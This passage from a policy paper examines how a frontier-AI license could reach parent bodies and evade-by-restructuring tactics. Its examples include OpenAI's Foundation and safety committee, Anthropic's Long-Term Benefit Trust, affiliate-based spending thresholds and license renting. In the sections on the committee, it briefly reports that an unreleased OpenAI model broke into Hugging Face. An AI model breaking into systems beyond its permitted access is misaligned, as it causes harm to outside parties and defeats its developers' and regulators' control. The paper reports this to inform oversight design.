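- *Each supplier's share of a developer's computing power, with notice periods and grounds for ending the contract.* Spending is only a rough substitute, because developers pay different prices for the same capacity. A supplier with 15% of the capacity could matter more than one with 30% if the developer could not move the work elsewhere.
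- *Loan agreements and convertible notes.* These would show whether a lender could block a budget, demand early repayment or become a large shareholder. At Larch, this is the only document that would reveal how much power Tarn has.

Companies would object to publishing these terms, since a competitor could use them in its own negotiations. The regulator could keep the contracts confidential and publish only its conclusion, the percentage of each class of shares, and a list of the companies with rights over training, security or release. Outsiders could then see who had a say in a model's release without learning the price of the chips.

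## Nonprofit parents and trusts with a veto

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body outside the operating company that might stop a release. At OpenAI it is a committee of the Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which acts through the directors it elects.

A government could license only the operating companies and ignore the nonprofit parents and trusts. A veto can only stop a company from acting, so a model approved by both the regulator and a safety committee should be at least as safe as one approved by the regulator alone. That reasoning works if the regulator never relies on the veto, but a regulator with a small staff would probably review a company with a strong safety committee less strictly. It would then need to know that nobody could weaken the committee without telling it.

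### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025, with OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The state agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, and the nonprofit agreed to terms about who would control the new company.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares in the PBC, called Class N. (Anthropic's Class N shares are the nonvoting shares held by its business partners.) While the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so a regulator would have to check the PBC's certificate of incorporation to learn whether anyone else can. Only the Foundation's board can decide whether to give up the shares.

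The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing its stated mission, selling its material assets and creating other shares that vote on directors. It does not need this approval to train or release a model. The Foundation exercises its power over models through its Safety and Security Committee.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs this four-person committee, according to an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025). The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman (Peters, The Verge, 2024). The nonprofit's board authorized the committee in September 2024 to oversee safety and security in "model development and deployment" across OpenAI.

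A committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over the managers of another, so the memorandum requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. He may attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors regularly receive.

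On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and may not weigh it against profit as they usually would. The effect of this rule therefore depends largely on what they treat as a safety issue. A board that moved a launch forward by a month to beat a competitor might call that a commercial decision. The people who can usually sue a company's directors are its shareholders, who have little reason to complain about an early launch.

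The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The state can hire experts to review the notice at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The Foundation must also warn the state before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for this warning. California has no right of approval in any of these cases.

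Delaware's conditions largely match California's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware also requires advance notice of significant changes in governance. Both states gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, counting Kolter, who do not sit on the PBC's board. Delaware's review took more than a year. OpenAI dropped its first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, after pressure from both attorneys general.

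### Why the attorneys general are not safety licensors

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were both supervising a charity, OpenAI's nonprofit. California law makes its attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate there. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity." Safety was part of the negotiations because the nonprofit's mission includes developing AI safely.

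This authority does not extend to companies with no charity in the group, so neither office could have demanded a safety committee at Meta or SpaceX. It also depends on questions that a safety regulator would not treat as decisive. California did not object partly on the understanding that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. If the Foundation gave up its Class N shares for a very high price and argued that the money would serve its mission better than control had, a charity supervisor might accept a deal that an AI regulator would refuse.

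The attorneys general also lack the powers of a licensing authority. California would have to take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it cannot suspend a training run while it waits. It can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review corporate transactions, but not to test models. Officials can meet the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and the PBC's senior staff every quarter. These meetings help them follow the company's plans but are too infrequent for judging a release.

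Charity law has given the committee's role legal backing it would otherwise lack, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

### What a license on OpenAI Group PBC would miss

Suppose the government licenses only OpenAI Group PBC and lets it release any model that passes certain tests. A new model passes, but the committee asks for three more weeks to study how it behaves on long tasks. The PBC releases it anyway. The PBC has met every condition of its license but broken its contract with the Foundation. Enforcing that contract is up to the Foundation, which could sue or replace the directors. California could put pressure on the Foundation, but the PBC is not a party to the memorandum.

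If the Foundation's board dissolved the committee, or replaced Kolter with someone who approves everything, the PBC would have done nothing, so the regulator would have nobody to hold responsible. California would be told in advance if the committee lost authority, but it might not be told about a new chair, because the memorandum names Kolter only as chair at the time of the recapitalization.

The committee's minutes also belong to the Foundation. After an accident, investigators would want to know whether any member had objected, but if they had a right to inspect only the PBC, they might get only the briefings it had sent to the committee.

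A regulator relying on the committee would also need to know the limits of its powers. The memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt a release, but leaves open whether its power to require "mitigation measures" covers stopping a training run. This matters because OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. The committee also cannot recall a model from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models under its own contract and which the Foundation does not control.

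A regulator's order could conflict with the veto. If the regulator told the PBC to replace a dangerous model with a corrected version within a day, and the committee had not approved that version, the PBC would have to disobey one of them. The license should say that the committee can add precautions but cannot block an emergency order.

### Three ways to bind the Foundation

*Making the Foundation a co-licensee* would follow the practice at nuclear plants, where the license names the owners as well as the operator. The regulator could then inspect and punish the Foundation directly. But the Foundation trains no models, and a license shared on equal terms would make a charity responsible for engineering decisions. A large fine would also use up money that California's attorney general has a duty to protect for charitable purposes.

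*Making the contract a license condition* would require the PBC to keep its agreement with the Foundation in force, obey the committee, and get the regulator's approval for any amendment. The early release in the example would then breach the license. This remedy is the easiest to write because it puts no duties on the parent, but the PBC cannot stop its parent from dissolving the committee. The license could therefore bar new releases whenever the committee lacked a chair or enough members, which would give the Foundation a strong financial reason to keep the committee going.

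*Taking undertakings from the Foundation* would mean having it promise the regulator that it will keep its Class N shares and a qualified committee, report changes in membership, hand over records, and never direct the PBC to break its license. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, already requires network companies to obtain an undertaking from whoever ultimately controls them not to cause a breach of the license. That promise is made to the licensed company, which would have to enforce it against its own owner. An AI law should require the promise to be made to the regulator.

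| Event | License on the PBC only | Foundation as co-licensee | Contract as a condition | Undertakings from the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PBC releases a model against the committee's decision | No breach | Breach only if the license mentions the committee | Breach by the PBC | No breach by the PBC; the Foundation might have to enforce its contract |
| The Foundation dissolves the committee | No breach | Breach only if the license requires a committee | Releases stop, though the PBC did nothing wrong | Breach by the Foundation |
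| Investigators want the committee's minutes | Only what the PBC holds | Full access | Only what the PBC holds | Access, if the Foundation promised it |
| The PBC cannot pay a fine | No claim on the Foundation | Possible claim on charitable assets | No claim on the Foundation | No claim, unless the Foundation guaranteed payment |

A license condition and undertakings would together cover the first three events without making the Foundation responsible for everything the PBC does. The fourth event matters less at OpenAI than at a company with no money of its own.

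### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Preserving the Foundation's control is worth the trouble only if that control is real. In October 2025, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it illusory because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Some of the memorandum's terms support the critics. All but two of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the PBC's board. The PBC gives the Foundation free staff and services, and most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the PBC, so halting a release could reduce that wealth. The person who signed for the nonprofit also came from the business side, as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Corporate groups often share lawyers, but an independent parent might have used its own.

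OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control, and the Foundation can replace the PBC's whole board. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each. Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee considers the full range of safety and security questions, well beyond existential risks.

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from the staff and Microsoft helped bring him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board needed nobody's permission to dismiss him, but it could not make the decision last against their opposition. Staff and investors would probably resist the delay of one model less than the loss of a chief executive. If a license made the committee's decisions binding on the PBC, staff would also find it harder to reverse them by threatening to resign.

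The courts have not settled the matter either. Elon Musk, a co-founder who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of "stealing a charity" and asked for their removal, more than $100 billion for the nonprofit and a reversal of the restructuring. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

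The verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI* rested on time limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. So it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether the Foundation controls the PBC. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge was reluctant to undo what public officials had negotiated. Donor lawsuits seem an unreliable way to police a nonprofit's control, which leaves the job to the attorneys general or a licensing authority.

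The committee's conduct in 2026 should be the best evidence, but little of it is public. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee." Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "critical," the highest danger level in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and instead cited the committee's oversight of the review.

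OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models and then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns researchers had raised, and quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Neither NPR nor ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), which quotes Altman announcing the August pause, mentions the committee.

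The committee may have insisted on these pauses in private, or managers may have acted before it needed to. Kolter declined in his 2025 interview to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the committee was strong or idle. A license could require the committee to report each decision confidentially to the regulator.

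Four committee members also cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they depend on what the company's staff tell them. In August, the Financial Times reported, according to ETV Bharat, that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it and said research leaders in each risk area now reported to Jain. If the license relies on the committee, it should also guarantee the committee its own budget for outside testers.

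### What Anthropic's trustees can do

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so its founders had to create an independent body. Its outside lawyers described the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Trust, a group of experts in AI and ethics, would gradually gain power over the board. Global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the Trust, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

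Anthropic's Trust works through the company's directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, identifies a likely mechanism in the company's charter, which requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the action.

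To stop a release this way, the trustees might have to replace a director, and the new board would then have to vote and instruct the managers. OpenAI's committee can act directly. But Anthropic's safety and risk committee belongs to the company's own board, so a license held by Anthropic, PBC would cover it.

A single vacancy can leave the Trust without its board majority. According to loops, the board had seven seats in early October 2026, before Anthropic adopted its charter for the stock market listing. Shareholders had elected three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to for more than four months, with three directors on each side and Dario Amodei, as chief executive,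 able to break a tie.

The listing may make it harder for the Trust to control the fourth seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary, describes a board on which the Trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to appointing or removing that director, and the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei will sit on it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the summary is accurate, the Trust's majority depends on a director the founders accept. A regulator could check this in the final charter.

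### Who can change the Trust's terms

Outsiders have doubted the Trust's permanence for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written summary of an earlier charter, says that amending the Trust's terms requires an 85% vote from November 2025.

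According to loops, Anthropic's charter of September 2026 had no provision for overriding the Trust, and the Trust had to consent before its special share could be turned into an ordinary one. The author inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit the trustees' choice of directors.

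The charter for the listing changes the balance again. Founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust, but Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to Reuters.

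A regulator therefore cannot assume that the Trust it examines when it grants a license will have the same powers five years later. It should require the applicant to submit both agreements with its application and to report every amendment.

### Whether a regulator could bind the trustees

A traditional trust is not a legal person, so it could not hold a license itself. The Trust's lawyers set it up under Delaware common law as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The trustees hold the Class T share and owe the duties, so a regulator would have to bind them, and each new trustee, in their role as trustees. Congress handled a similar problem in banking with the Bank Holding Company Act, which counts most long-lasting trusts as companies, so one that controls a bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval.

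Punishing the Trust would be harder than punishing the OpenAI Foundation. The Class T share pays nothing, so the Trust lacks the money to pay a fine. European bank supervisors can suspend a holding company's votes, but suspending the Trust's votes would strengthen the founders, whom the Trust is meant to check. The regulator could disqualify a trustee who broke an undertaking, or forbid Anthropic to release new models until the Trust complied.

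Undertakings from the trustees would work better for Anthropic than making them co-licensees, because the company itself does nearly everything a license would regulate. The trustees could promise to report changes in their membership, share any notice they receive about the transfer of a model, and fill empty board seats within 60 days. The last promise would have required them to replace Kreps by the end of July.

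## Reorganizing around the license

The owners of a licensed company can usually sell it or change what it does and whom it employs. Lawyers can form a new Delaware corporation in a day. Engineers can change employers by signing a contract, and copying a large model's weights can take minutes. If the government withdrew Larch Research's license, Larch Holdings could have a second research company running within weeks unless the law prevented it. A group could also avoid needing a license in the first place by dividing its work so that no single company was large enough to require one.

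### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Companies are most tempted to divide their work when a law covers them according to their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for such a law in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They thought training compute was becoming a poor guide to what a model could do. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models in coding and math, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Developers could also argue over what to count, such as failed runs or the computing that produced synthetic training data. Some dangers also come from the company rather than any one model, such as when it guards a valuable algorithm badly or hires a saboteur.

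Their sample definition covers an "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration and left open what the law should require of those it covers, which could range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's.

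Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the objection that a developer could set up several companies and divide its research spending so that none of them reached the threshold. They replied that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as veil piercing, substantive consolidation, the integrated-enterprise test and common control. They added that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so an attempt would be particularly obvious.

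The point about numbers is convincing but incomplete. A regulator watching ten firms would notice if one split its laboratory in three, but it would also need a legal basis for counting the three together.

### Three companies at $600 million each

Suppose Larch Holdings divides its research among three subsidiaries that each spend $600 million a year. The group spends $1.8 billion, but none of the subsidiaries is a covered developer under the sample definition.

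Larch Holdings itself might be, because if it pays the bills, a regulator could argue that it has spent $1.8 billion on research. Larch would answer that it only bought shares in its subsidiaries, which then spent the money. If Tarn Cloud lent the money directly to each subsidiary, the regulator could not make even that argument.

Adding the words "together with its affiliates" would solve the problem. American laws on frontier AI already count affiliates' revenue in a similar way. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept the addition, since their conclusion refers to "related entities acting in concert." But its effect would still depend on how the law defined an affiliate.

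| How the law counts | Larch's voting stakes in the three | Spending counted for each company | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | 100%, 100%, 100% | $600 million | No |
| With affiliates, control starting above 50% | 100%, 100%, 100% | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| With affiliates, control starting above 50% | 100%, 45%, 45% | $600 million | No |
| With affiliates, control starting at 25% | 100%, 45%, 45% | $1.8 billion | Yes |

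In the third row, Larch has sold 55% of two subsidiaries to outside investors. It might still run both, through contracts or because the other shareholders each hold small stakes. A percentage test would therefore need to be paired with a test of actual influence, as in banking.

Larch could also make its spending look smaller. Suppose one subsidiary uses $800 million worth of computing, and a sister company that owns data centers charges it only $200 million. The subsidiary's accounts would understate the cost of its research by $600 million. SB 1047 avoided this by valuing a model's training at the average market price of cloud computing, regardless of what the developer had paid.

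A group could also avoid a calendar-year threshold by splitting its spending across two years. If it spent $1.8 billion at a steady rate from July to the following June, it would record $900 million in each calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to avoid this way because it adds up AI spending over 36 months.

Each of the three subsidiaries could still afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and a law like California's would cover any that carried one out. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that legislators could combine the two kinds of trigger. Companies would have much less to gain from splitting up if a law applied to any company that had trained such a model or belonged to a group spending $1 billion.

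### What the four doctrines would do

**Veil piercing** lets a court hold owners liable for their company's debts. One case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), began when a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The defendant, Carlton, owned shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that dividing the fleet and insuring it so thinly was not enough to make him personally liable. The judges reasoned that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. A court that followed this reasoning would not pierce the veil just because Larch had divided its laboratory. Veil piercing also determines who is liable for a debt, so it would not make any of the three subsidiaries apply for a license.

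**Substantive consolidation** lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. In the *Owens Corning* case of 2005, a federal appeals court refused to do this for a building materials group. It required proof either that the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or that separating their accounts would hurt all the creditors. An AI regulator could use the doctrine only after a developer had gone bankrupt.

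**The integrated-enterprise test** is much closer to what a licensing law needs. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a radio station in Mobile, Alabama, that belonged to a group of stations. The National Labor Relations Board then took radio cases only above $100,000 in yearly receipts, a limit that the group exceeded but the station by itself did not. The Court counted the whole group's receipts because the stations shared operations, management, control of labor relations and ownership.

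Larch's three subsidiaries would probably meet that test if one team managed them all. But courts do not apply it to every statute. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to use the four factors for job discrimination laws, which exempt very small employers. It would count affiliates together only in narrower cases, such as when an owner had split the business to escape the law. Larch could say it split its laboratory for tax reasons.

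The **common control** test is met when the same owner controls each company, and it needs no proof of bad motive. It would cover Larch's subsidiaries on the first day. It works in banking because Congress wrote it into the Bank Holding Company Act and the Federal Reserve filled in the details. It is the only one of the four doctrines that would reliably answer the objection about divided spending, but legislators would have to put it in the statute themselves.

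### SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities

California legislators tried to write an anti-evasion rule for AI in 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable. The court first has to find two things, and one without the other is not enough:

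- In designing their corporate structure, the affiliated companies took steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability."
- Because of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order.

The clause improves on ordinary veil piercing because a court that made both findings would have to pierce the veil. But it would not have helped much at Larch. Suppose Larch Research spent $400 million on computing for a model and then broke the law in a way that hurt people. SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of that cost ($40 million) for a first violation and up to 30% ($120 million) for a later one. Larch Research has $60 million in the bank, so the state could not collect the full $120 million from it. If Larch's lawyers had divided the group years earlier to save tax, nobody would have purposely avoided liability, and Larch Holdings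 would owe nothing.

Purpose would be hard to prove even where it existed, because the state would need emails or board papers explaining the structure, and lawyers would have written many of them in confidence. Legislators could drop the purpose finding and keep the second, which would make the parent liable whenever the licensee could not pay. Investors would object that this removes limited liability for careful owners as well as devious ones. A cap on the parent's liability, like the one in bank capital plans, would partly answer that objection.

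The clause also covered only liability after a violation, not which companies had to comply. The bill's definition of a "person," which included a "group of persons acting in concert," was more relevant to that question. Under that definition, California could have argued that several Larch companies following one research plan were a single developer, without proving that anyone meant to escape the law. Because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, no court has tested either provision.

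### The 50% rule for exports

The US Commerce Department has dealt for years with companies that reappear under new names. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. BIS used to apply a listing to a company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, unless they were listed too. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS explained that listed companies could create new companies to deceive exporters, and that it kept having to publish further rules to add them.

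The Affiliates Rule, effective September 29, 2025, replaced that approach with the 50% ownership threshold that the Treasury Department already used for sanctions. A foreign company is restricted automatically if listed companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. The rule therefore covers a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. It would not apply if the stakes were 30% and 15%, but BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that the exporter must look into. An exporter can be liable even for an honest mistake about who owns its customer.

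The rule operated for six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force as of early December 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that BIS has not changed the rule's text, which will apply again when the suspension ends unless the bureau acts.

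The United States agreed to the suspension in a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on exporting rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension had little to do with how well the rule worked. If Congress wants the affiliate provisions of an AI law to survive trade negotiations, it should put them in the statute, where an agency cannot suspend them.

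A copy of the Affiliates Rule would also miss the most likely evasion at Larch, because the rule extends only from a listed company to the companies it owns. If the government barred Larch Research and its subsidiaries from training, Larch Holdings could set up a new research company that could train instead. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover Larch Holdings and everything it controls.

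### Moving abroad or starting again

A group could also move its training to a country with no license. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how spyware sellers set up subsidiaries across borders to escape export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, created one outside Israel to reach European customers. The think tank sees the same weakness in AI controls, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely ties to China's military.

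The spyware vendors and the Chinese companies faced rules on sales, while an American developer would be trying to escape a rule on training, but the remedy is similar. Congress could require a license for training by any company that an American group controls, wherever the computers are, and for any release in the United States. On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a broadly similar rule for chips, meant to stop people from evading export restrictions by using machines remotely in a third country. But if Larch's owners moved the whole group abroad, the United States would be left mainly with its power over American sales and chip exports.

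The simplest way to evade regulators is to close one company and open another. Trucking and bus regulators call the new company a chameleon carrier. In August 2008 a bus crashed near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. Its operator, Iguala BusMex, was a new company, and federal regulators had recently ordered its owner's earlier company, Angel Tours, to stop running buses. Since 2012, federal regulators have had a procedure for treating such a company as a continuation of the old one. They compare owners, managers, addresses, vehicles and similar details.

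An AI regulator could compare staff, weights, computing contracts and owners. The Atlantic Council recommends tracking people as well as companies, because spyware founders and employees routinely reappear at new firms. A licensing law would need to limit this tracking. Most of Larch Research's engineers would have had no part in the decision that led to the loss of its license, and they should be able to work elsewhere. A bar on new licenses should follow the owners and the executives who were responsible.

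### Approval when control changes

A group may also change hands for honest reasons after the government has examined it and issued a license. Nuclear law addresses this most directly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* forbids the transfer of a reactor license "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control" unless the NRC consents in writing. The ban covers voluntary and involuntary transfers, so it would apply to a lender that took over a bankrupt owner. Before consenting, the NRC must find that the new holder is qualified.

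A direct transfer gives the license to a new holder, as when a utility sells its plant. In an indirect transfer, the holder stays the same but a company above it changes. According to the NRC's *Reactor License Transfers*, a background paper of January 2020, the commission had reviewed more than 115 applications since 1999, about five or six a year, and most were indirect. The commission checks the proposed owner's technical ability and finances. Technical ability is seldom an issue in an indirect transfer, because the same company still runs the reactor.

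The NRC can also consent with conditions. In 1999, AmerGen wanted to take over a reactor at Three Mile Island, but a British company owned half of AmerGen, and American law forbids foreign control of a reactor. The commission required that AmerGen's American half-owner keep control of safety decisions and that US citizens make them. An AI regulator could use the same approach if a foreign fund bought into a developer.

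The procedure may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of its licensing code. The commission is due to review a final version around the end of the year.

The table compares a law that followed the nuclear rule with one that only forbade a licensee to assign its license to someone else.

| Event | Under a simple ban on assignment | Under a rule like the NRC's |
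|---|---|---|
| An outsider buys the licensee's parent | The license continues, and nobody examines the buyer | The license continues only with prior consent |
| The licensee merges into another company and disappears | The license lapses, unless a court decides that the surviving company inherited it | The surviving company needs approval as the new holder |
| Another company hires the licensee's staff and licenses its technology | The license continues, although most of the staff have gone | The same; the other company needs its own license to train |
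| An outsider does the work under the licensee's name | The license continues | The arrangement may need consent |

Control can also move without any sale. At Anthropic, power will pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust once enough founders have left. A rule that applied only to mergers and share purchases would not cover that change. But ordinary trading in a listed company's shares should not need approval. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Elon Musk kept most of the votes.

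### xAI's merger into SpaceX

If xAI had held a frontier AI license when SpaceX took it over in February 2026, Musk could have argued that the takeover needed no consent because he controlled both companies before and after, so control had not changed. The NRC would not accept that argument for a reactor, since it counts the creation of a new parent company as an indirect transfer.

Its approach makes sense for AI too. xAI now depends on SpaceX for money, and a different board sets its budget. The regulator would have needed to learn how SpaceX protects its networks and whether its losses could reduce xAI's safety spending, but not to investigate Musk again. The FCC has a simpler procedure for transfers that leave the same person in ultimate control, and an AI regulator could similarly promise a decision within, say, 30 days.

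The result would also have depended on which company held the license. If the subsidiary X.AI LLC had held it, the LLC could have kept it, subject to consent for the new parent. If X.AI Holdings Corp. had held it, the second of the two planned mergers could have ended the licensed corporation, and the LLC that absorbed it would have needed approval as a new holder. Without that approval in advance, xAI would have had to stop training on the day of the merger.

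### Deals that move the people and leave the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of the start-up Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Suleyman became head of the new Microsoft AI division. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a nonexclusive license to its models. Microsoft bought no Inflection shares, and Inflection remained a separate company, appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers.

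Competition authorities decided that the form of the deal did not determine its effect. In Britain, the CMA concluded in September 2024 that a team with its know-how could count as an enterprise, so it could review the hiring as a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

Under the nuclear rule, Inflection would have kept a frontier license if it had held one, because nobody had transferred the license or gained control of the company. But a regulator would have granted the license partly because of the people who then left. The NRC asks how far a plant's staff and organization will change only when somebody applies for a transfer. Inflection probably would not have needed a license under California's threshold, since it said it had used about 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2.

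A frontier license therefore needs a separate condition on staff. It could require the company to tell the regulator within a few days if the officer responsible for safety left, or if a third of its research and security staff left within three months. The company would then not be allowed to begin new training runs until it showed that the remaining team was qualified. It should keep its permission to store existing weights, because it would still have to guard them.

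Microsoft would have needed its own license to train a frontier model with its new staff, because the technology agreement would not have transferred Inflection's license. If the law also restricted possession of frontier weights, Microsoft would have needed permission before it received a copy.

Companies constantly hire from one another, so a rule requiring approval for every group of departing researchers would make it hard for employees to leave and would slow down start-ups. The duty should fall on the company that has lost its staff and still holds a license, not on the people who leave.

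### Renting a license

A company without a license may find it easier to pay to use another company's. On February 2, 2005, a chartered jet bound for Chicago ran off the end of the runway while trying to take off from Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. It crossed a six-lane highway, hit a car and crashed into a warehouse. Everyone survived, but several people were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots had tried to take off with the plane's weight too far forward.

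Platinum Jet Management supplied the airplane and the pilots but had no federal certificate for charter flights. It used the certificate of Darby Aviation, an Alabama company, under an agreement with Darby. On paper, Darby was responsible for the flight. The board found that Darby had failed to keep operational control of the flights Platinum Jet made under its certificate. It also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for inspecting Darby's operations poorly and for tacitly approving arrangements of this kind. One of Platinum Jet's founders later went to prison.

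The FAA had examined Darby, but passengers flew with Platinum Jet. The same thing could happen with a frontier license. Suppose Rowan AI has no license and pays Larch Research, which has one, $50 million to be the official trainer of its next model. Rowan's engineers write the code and watch the run on computers they rent from Tarn Cloud, while Larch signs the reports to the regulator. Larch's license appears to cover the work because Larch is named as the trainer, though none of its staff could tell whether a test had gone wrong.

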